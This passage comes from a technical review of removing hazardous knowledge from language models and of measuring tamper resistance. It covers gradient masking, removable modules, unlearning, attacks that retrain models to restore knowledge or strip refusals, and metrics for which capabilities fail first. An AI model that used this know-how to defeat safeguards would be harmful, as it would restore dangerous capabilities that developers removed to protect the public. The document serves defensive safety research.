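The method is useful because of what happens to unlabelled dangerous text in the fourth step. If every dangerous example had a label, a filter would achieve the same result with less work.

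### Why unlabelled examples drift to the designated weights

The labelled examples give the designated weights a head start, and gradient descent tends to reinforce whichever part of a network already handles an input. Suppose two pathways contribute to the same prediction about viruses, each through two weights in a row. Labelled examples have raised the designated pathway's first weight to 2, while the other pathway's is 0.1. The gradient for each second weight is proportional to the first weight in its pathway, so one unlabelled sentence about viruses changes the designated pathway's second weight 20 times as much as the other's.

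Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they turned the masking off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the designated weights than English text did, relative to the size of those weights. In the rest of the network, the gradients from English text were only slightly larger, so gradient size does not fully explain the result.

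Some knowledge still reaches the other weights. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text the model read, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the designated weights, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model that had read about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let through its full effect. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

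In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain a lot of biology. At any given level of general ability, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

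With this method, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain its biology knowledge, the same as with strict filtering and only slightly more than the 325 steps with weak filtering. After RMU, it needed only 50. Since the loss lasts about as long as it does with filtering, the method's advantage over filtering is in what the model loses before release.

### One training run, several models

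Deleting the designated weights is optional, so a developer could keep the complete model for approved users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM adds one small module per subject to each layer, next to a large core that is always active.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module work together. The module always learns from the text, but in the main experiment the core learned from it only half the time. Letting the core learn more often makes the model better at virology but the separation less clean. On general text, the core always learns, and one randomly chosen module sometimes joins in so that the core learns to work with a module present. After training, a developer can switch any module on or off. With four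 modules, one training run gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each.

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. Together they made up about 1% of the training text. GRAM nearly matched filtering in both what the model kept and what it lost, and it needed only one training run to produce five versions of the model, where filtering needed five.

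The researchers scored each model by its compute ratio, the share of ordinary training an unfiltered model needs to predict a subject equally well. A score of 1 means nothing is missing. When only half the training data had labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lose, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM scored lower because unlabelled text again ended up in the modules. But a model that scores 0.60 still retains much of the subject, because its predictions are as good as those of an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training.

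In the recovery tests, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a missing subject and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while the same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method. They describe this test as representing a limited attacker and expect that more data would restore part of the knowledge even in filtered models.

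The scaling study covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The models kept virology and lost the other three subjects. Larger models fell further behind unfiltered models on the missing subjects but stayed close on general text and virology. Small models learn mostly the general structure of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more about specific subjects, so they lose more when a subject is absent.

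Resistance to retraining also appeared to improve with model size, but the attack used half a million tokens of fine-tuning at every size while the amount of pretraining grew, so it was milder relative to pretraining for the larger models. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend.

The simpler method of training a model on filtered data and then adding a separate LoRA adapter for each subject did almost as well. The adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and they had no advantage over filtering when labels were missing. They may be the more practical choice for a developer who has reliable labels and needs one subject at a time.

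### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model and cannot afford to retrain it from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. The method copies the experts that hazardous text activates unusually often, then trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

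Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, lowered its WMDP biology score by 48.4 percentage points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised the model's hazardous-knowledge score from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone.

That comparison favours the new method in one respect, because the developer puts the extra experts back during fine-tuning, when they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and deletes them again before release. The result is encouraging for developers who want to keep improving a model, but it shows much less about what happens when someone else downloads the released version, which lacks those experts.

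### A model can use what it has never learned

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can use a fact supplied in its prompt without having memorised it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breakers prevented this, because they disrupt the model's handling of the subject whether the facts come from training or from the prompt. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

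The objection has become more serious as models have gained search tools, because an agent that can look up papers while it works has access to much of what its developer filtered out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds little. This is convincing for their test, because they wrote the questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less convincing for a capable model that could read fifty papers, notice which methods fit together and correct a beginner's mistakes. The test did not measure that kind of help, which depends on general reasoning that filtering is meant to leave intact.

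Filtering therefore protects best when dangerous facts are hard to find, and hardly at all when a quick search would turn them up. Rathi and Radford add that a model working from supplied text would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. This helps only when a company runs the model itself.

For closed models, the weakness can be useful. A company could filter its model and then give approved virologists access to a database of the missing papers. Other users would get the same model without the database.

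### Proxies, model size and dual-use labels

Most of these experiments removed something harmless, such as medicine, Spanish or Lisp, because small models know too little about weapons for researchers to measure whether that knowledge was removed. Many report only how well a model predicts text. Worse predictions on virology papers are a sign of missing knowledge, but nobody has established how bad they must be before a model is useless to someone planning an attack. The *Deep Ignorance* models come closest to the real problem, although WMDP, the benchmark used to test them, is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

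The models were also small by current standards. The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers stopped once the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP biology. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports gradient routing in models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers attached small modules to already trained models and removed unwanted behaviours rather than knowledge.

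Filtering has so far worked better on larger models, which lost more of the target subject than smaller ones in both language and protein experiments. This trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages that slip past a filter. Evidence on retraining is already mixed, since the retraining needed to recover the missing subject, as a share of pretraining, fell with size in Rathi and Radford's language models but rose in the protein models.

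Results also depend on how developers build the filter. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and that filtering narrow scientific topics has worked less well than filtering whole fields. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to find out why.

Labels also describe a text's topic without measuring what a model learns from it. In an experiment for *Bergson* (2026), a software library that traces a model's abilities back to its training data, researchers fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on mostly hazardous text and estimated which tokens had helped it most on biosecurity questions. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. A filter that could find such tokens in advance might delete far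 less text for the same effect. More worryingly, text that looks harmless could also be influential, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem.

Better labels would not help where one passage teaches both a useful skill and a dangerous one. For example, finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the programmer wants to fix it or exploit it. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate the two cleanly in such cases. A developer can still put the whole overlapping subject in a removable module, but removing it would take the knowledge away from the hospital as well as from an attacker.

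## How the order of failure could be measured

Nobody has a standard way to measure the order in which an AI system's capabilities fail. Even tamper resistance, which is simpler to measure, had no standard evaluation when the *TamperBench* stress tests appeared in February 2026. Research groups had used different attacks, tests and stopping points, so nobody could rank their results. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers found that the best lasted several hundred.

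### A measure built from common practice

The measure proposed here is a new combination of steps that researchers already use separately. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Raw accuracy is a poor starting point, because a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% on a four-option test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. The share of answers it really knows is then

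known share = (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1)

and a negative result counts as zero. A score of 70% on a four-option test gives (2.8 − 1) / 3 = 0.6.

Retention is the known share under a given level of pressure, divided by the known share before any pressure. The failure point is the lowest level of pressure at which retention falls below a threshold that the tester chose in advance. Two failure points then give

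order ratio = failure point of the benign capability / failure point of the dangerous capability

A ratio above 1 means that the dangerous capability failed first. The accuracies in this example are invented, and the pressure is further training.

| Training steps | Dangerous: accuracy | Dangerous: retention | Benign: accuracy | Benign: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
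| 100 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the dangerous capability fell below the threshold within 100 steps and the benign one was still above it after 1,000, so the order ratio is more than 10. With a threshold of 0.8, the dangerous capability failed somewhere between 0 and 100 steps and the benign one somewhere between 100 and 1,000, so we know only that the ratio is above 1. Testing the model at more points would narrow the range of possible ratios.

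A tester can avoid choosing a threshold by adding up the capability lost over the whole run. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) does this with the area under a forgetting curve, which plots how far a score has fallen at each training step. If the three points in the example are joined by straight lines, the model was missing an average of 64% of its dangerous capability and 16% of its benign capability over the 1,000 steps. This measure uses all the data but does not show when either capability became too weak to use.

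The same scheme works for safeguards. A refusal rate needs no correction for chance, because a model can't pass a refusal test by guessing among four options. A safeguard outlasts the capability it guards if its failure point comes later.

### When pressure restores a capability

A model that has unlearned hazardous biology starts near chance, so calculating retention from that starting point would mean dividing by almost zero. It makes more sense to measure retention against the original model, before the developer removed anything. The tester then replaces the dangerous failure point with a recovery point, the lowest pressure at which the dangerous capability rises back above the threshold.

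Suppose the original model scored 0.65 on the dangerous test and unlearning lowered this to 0.28, which is 8% of the original known share. After 100 steps of retraining, the score is 0.50, or 63% of that share. Benign accuracy falls as slowly as in the first example. With a threshold of 0.6, the dangerous capability recovers within 100 steps and the benign one is still above the threshold after 1,000, so the ratio is again more than 10. A high ratio was desirable in the first example, but here it means that an attacker regains the dangerous skill long before losing anything useful. A self-destruction defence aims for a ratio below 1, meaning that the model becomes useless before the dangerous skill returns.

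A published ratio needs a label showing whether the pressure removed the dangerous capability or restored it. For a model pretrained on filtered data, the reference would be a similar model trained on unfiltered data.

### A limit on what the attacker may lose

*TamperBench* compares a safeguard with general capability. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. For each pair of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the search can select settings that ruin the model, as it did with Qwen3-8B.

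The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether an answer complies with a dangerous request and how specific and convincing it is. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. An attacker could always make the safeguard fail first, while the model kept 90% of its general score. Allowing a 20% loss in general score instead of 10% led to still more harmful answers, especially from two of the smaller Qwen models.

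The limit rests on one test of general knowledge, MMLU-Pro, from which the researchers used a sample of 560 questions. When tampering lowered that score by at least 10%, scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This is reassuring, but the limit depends more on the opposite case, in which the MMLU-Pro score holds steady while another ability collapses. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found this kind of hidden loss in compressed models, whose average scores could stay acceptable after particular abilities had weakened.

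*TamperBench* also scores harmful answers but does not separately test hazardous knowledge in these experiments. Its results can show that the safeguard failed before the benign capability, but not where the dangerous capability falls in the order.

### Keeping knowledge and willingness apart

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure the missing part. They define

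effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

and calculate it before and after removing a model's safeguards. The difference is the safety gap. A model that answers 80% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 90%, it scores 0.72.

To measure compliance, the researchers used another AI model to generate questions without answers: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. To measure knowledge, they compared the probabilities that the tested model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the start of its reply. This yields an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

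The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. Effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 in most original models, whatever their size, but grew with size once the safeguards were removed, so testing only the original models would have missed this growth.

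The two factors are more informative about failure order than their product, because a product that falls by half could mean that the model forgot or that it became more reluctant. Raw accuracy also inflates the product, since a model that guesses every answer and complies with every request would score 0.25. Replacing raw accuracy with the known share would reduce that score to zero.

### Harmless questions that match the dangerous ones

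*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) divides the material into three groups to catch damage to harmless subjects close to the dangerous one. For hazardous knowledge, the groups are the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, the neighbouring MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security), and the rest of MMLU.

They also measure how steeply the loss on a group of texts depends on each weight, square the result and average over the texts. They then calculate how much unlearning changed this pattern of sensitivity for each group, using ordinary encyclopedia text as the unrelated group. They sort the models into four classes by the sizes of the three changes. The table gives an example of each class from Llama-3.1-8B. The drops are percentages of the original accuracy, and the last column shows how many percentage points of hazardous accuracy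 came back after a fixed amount of retraining.

| Class | Change in sensitivity | Example | Drop: hazardous | Drop: neighbouring | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Under 1.5% in every group | ATU | 0.1% | 1.6% | Under 1 |
| Partially localized | Larger for hazardous text than for neighbouring text | RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27.4 |
| Collateral dominant | At least as large for neighbouring text | Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30.2 |
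| Globally destructive | Over 1% for unrelated text, and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two changes | Gradient difference | 55.1% | 59.0% | Under 2 |

Gradient difference shows why the correction for guessing matters. Its 55.1% drop brought the model down to chance on the hazardous questions, removing its entire margin over guessing. RMU's 48.4% drop therefore removed about 88% of that margin.

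The last column is misleading on its own. Gradient difference had already caused general accuracy to collapse, and a broken model relearns little of anything, so the method looks far more resistant to retraining than RMU. A tester who recorded only the recovery of hazardous knowledge would have ranked the most destructive methods among the best. The no-op models also regained almost none of this knowledge, because they had not lost it in the first place.

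Measuring a model's internal sensitivity is a poor substitute for testing the model. DPO changed sensitivity by 17.8% on neighbouring text and 7.6% on hazardous text, yet accuracy on the neighbouring subjects fell by only 6.6%. Across twelve methods, the gap in sensitivity between the two groups was essentially unrelated to the gap in accuracy. A method's class also varies with the model it is applied to. RMU was partially localized on the Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on the much larger Qwen3-32B. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that nobody knows where in a model's weights a piece of knowledge is stored, so they cannot check whether their measure identifies the right location. For studying failure order, their matched groups are more useful than their sensitivity measure.

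### Comparing two rates of change

Failure points describe single moments, and two capabilities can change places later. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, offer a way to compare whole curves, though they studied how models improve with more training computation. They trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations each and fitted

error on one test / error on a baseline test = γ × Fᵈ

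where F is the amount of computation, γ sets the initial gap, and d is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If d is negative, the gap narrows as F grows. They interpret its sign only when resampling shows that chance is unlikely to explain it.

For one training dataset, the loss on science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and engineering loss shrank from 1.29 to 1.03, which makes d about −0.05. Models trained on another dataset predicted Singaporean English worse than Nigerian English at first, but better beyond about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Statements endorsing self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely with scale, but those endorsing scheming or resistance to correction mostly did not.

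A tester could replace computation with training steps and compare the errors on dangerous and benign questions. A positive d would then mean that the dangerous capability was deteriorating faster. In the worked example, the ratio of error rates rises only from 1.62 to 1.67 between 100 and 1,000 steps, because the dangerous score is already near chance and can't fall much further. Prediction loss has no such ceiling, so it would be a better measure. The method also assumes a fairly smooth trend, so it would describe a sudden collapse of refusals poorly.

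### Errors that could produce a false order

If the test of dangerous capabilities requires several steps of reasoning and the test of benign ones requires only recall, the dangerous-capability score may fall first for that reason alone. In the jailbreak-tax experiments, losses were larger on most tests that rely heavily on reasoning. A fairer comparison would use questions in the same format that require similar reasoning and that the original model answers about equally well.

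Small losses look larger when the starting score is low, as in the pruning experiments. On a 400-question test with four options per question, a model that falls from 30% to 29% has missed only four more questions but lost a fifth of its margin over guessing. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) warns that a retention ratio can also make a model with a weak baseline look better than it is, and reports absolute scores alongside the ratio. Results may also not carry over to models of other sizes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) concludes that tolerating compression at one scale is not enough evidence that models will tolerate it similarly at another.

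The correction for guessing has a weakness, because real models do not guess at random. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology. After the correction, a model that did this would appear to know 28% of the answers. Testers need to remove questions with clues like answer length before they calculate retention.

Averages can also hide which facts a model lost. Harmon and colleagues track individual questions, since getting one fact right does not make up for losing another. A fall from 70% to 66% could mean that a model lost four correct answers in a hundred, or that it lost fourteen and gained ten. On a dangerous subject, the ten new correct answers might matter more than the average.

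WMDP is used as a proxy for dangerous ability, but it mostly tests recall of facts. The planning and troubleshooting that a weapon also requires may fail at a different time. Dombrowski and colleagues say that a direct measure would give a model realistic, high-risk requests and compare its replies with experts' answers. They knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous. Multiple-choice scores can also miss a loss of useful ability. Fine-tuning that removed safeguards typically lowered the quality of models' answers to open-ended trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points but barely changed their multiple-choice accuracy.

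A model may score low on an ability it still has. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) describes compressed models that repeated the same words until a little ordinary fine-tuning restored their fluency. In one of the settings tested, their mathematical ability recovered least.

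A short round of harmless fine-tuning before the test would help separate the two cases, especially if a model that never learned the subject gets the same training for comparison.

A failure point should be measured across a range of training budgets and learning rates. *TamperBench* tested some defences against both a full-strength attack and a weaker one, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster against the weaker attack cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every tuned and untuned version in this comparison scored at least 0.82, so testing only the weaker attack would have made the defence look successful. Zloczower and colleagues' much longer retraining runs also suggest that testing a single budget is not enough.

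A defended model should be compared with an undefended one under the same pressure. If both have an order ratio of 10, the defence contributed nothing. The comparison should begin before any tampering, because some defences damage the model themselves. A published Llama model protected by TAR scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Measuring retention from the defended model's own starting score would hide this loss.

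The same training settings can put different amounts of pressure on two models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning on bad examples left Qwen3.8-27B almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that its unusual architecture may be responsible, because their LoRA matrices did not reach an important part of 48 of its 64 layers. A tester could mistake such a result for robustness. The training did converge, so checking how well the model learned its new training data would not be enough to catch this mistake. The tester should also try full fine-tuning.

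A model that gives false or harmful advice after fine-tuning may have become misaligned, or it may only have become less competent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures knowledge, coherence and refusals alongside bad behaviour, and trains comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. The researchers treat a result as doubtful if bad behaviour rises while capability falls by more than five percentage points.

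Among eight models, Ministral-3-14B showed the largest rise in bad behaviour, but it also lost 6.7 points of capability, so part of that rise may be incompetence. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability, but its bad behaviour rose less than half as much. The researchers also excluded incoherent answers. The share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, so the answers that remained may not have been typical. Each combination of model and training data used a single random seed, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

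### What a release decision could draw from it

Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, makes several recommendations that call for the same evidence, though it does not use the term "failure order." It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights in full, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and any modified versions that other people might make.

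A fast recovery point would count heavily against a green rating. If a few dozen steps of retraining restore a model's hazardous knowledge, its developer should judge the release as though the knowledge had never been removed. The framework comes close to this standard by asking developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, rather than how the released model behaves. It recommends simulated tampering and lists pruning, quantization, distillation and merging with other models among the changes to test. Each change could cause capabilities to fail in a different order.

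The framework also describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A developer could estimate the money, computing time and expertise needed to reach each failure or recovery point, and work out which of these users could reach it. However, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone, so the weakest users' own limits matter less, and the decision should depend on the most capable actor who is likely to try.

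An order ratio is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because a model might lose half its dangerous capability before any of its medical knowledge and still be more dangerous than anything else available. The framework compares a model's capabilities with those of existing tools and other models, and advises developers to suspend release if the model crosses a red line in areas such as biological threats. That comparison requires the model's absolute score on dangerous capabilities at each level of pressure. The ratio indicates what an attacker would sacrifice to reach that score.

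Developers should be more cautious when they are uncertain, because nobody can recall published weights. According to the framework, estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled interface, and developers should report this. For example, a developer whose tests stopped at 1,000 steps could state that the safeguard had not failed by then, without implying that it never would.

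A yellow rating would give the developer time to extend the tests. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group through an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Outside testers could look for gentler settings that restore a dangerous skill without damaging the model during such a period. The framework also advises developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they change the training data, the architecture or the tools a model can use, because a failure order measured on one version may not hold for the next.
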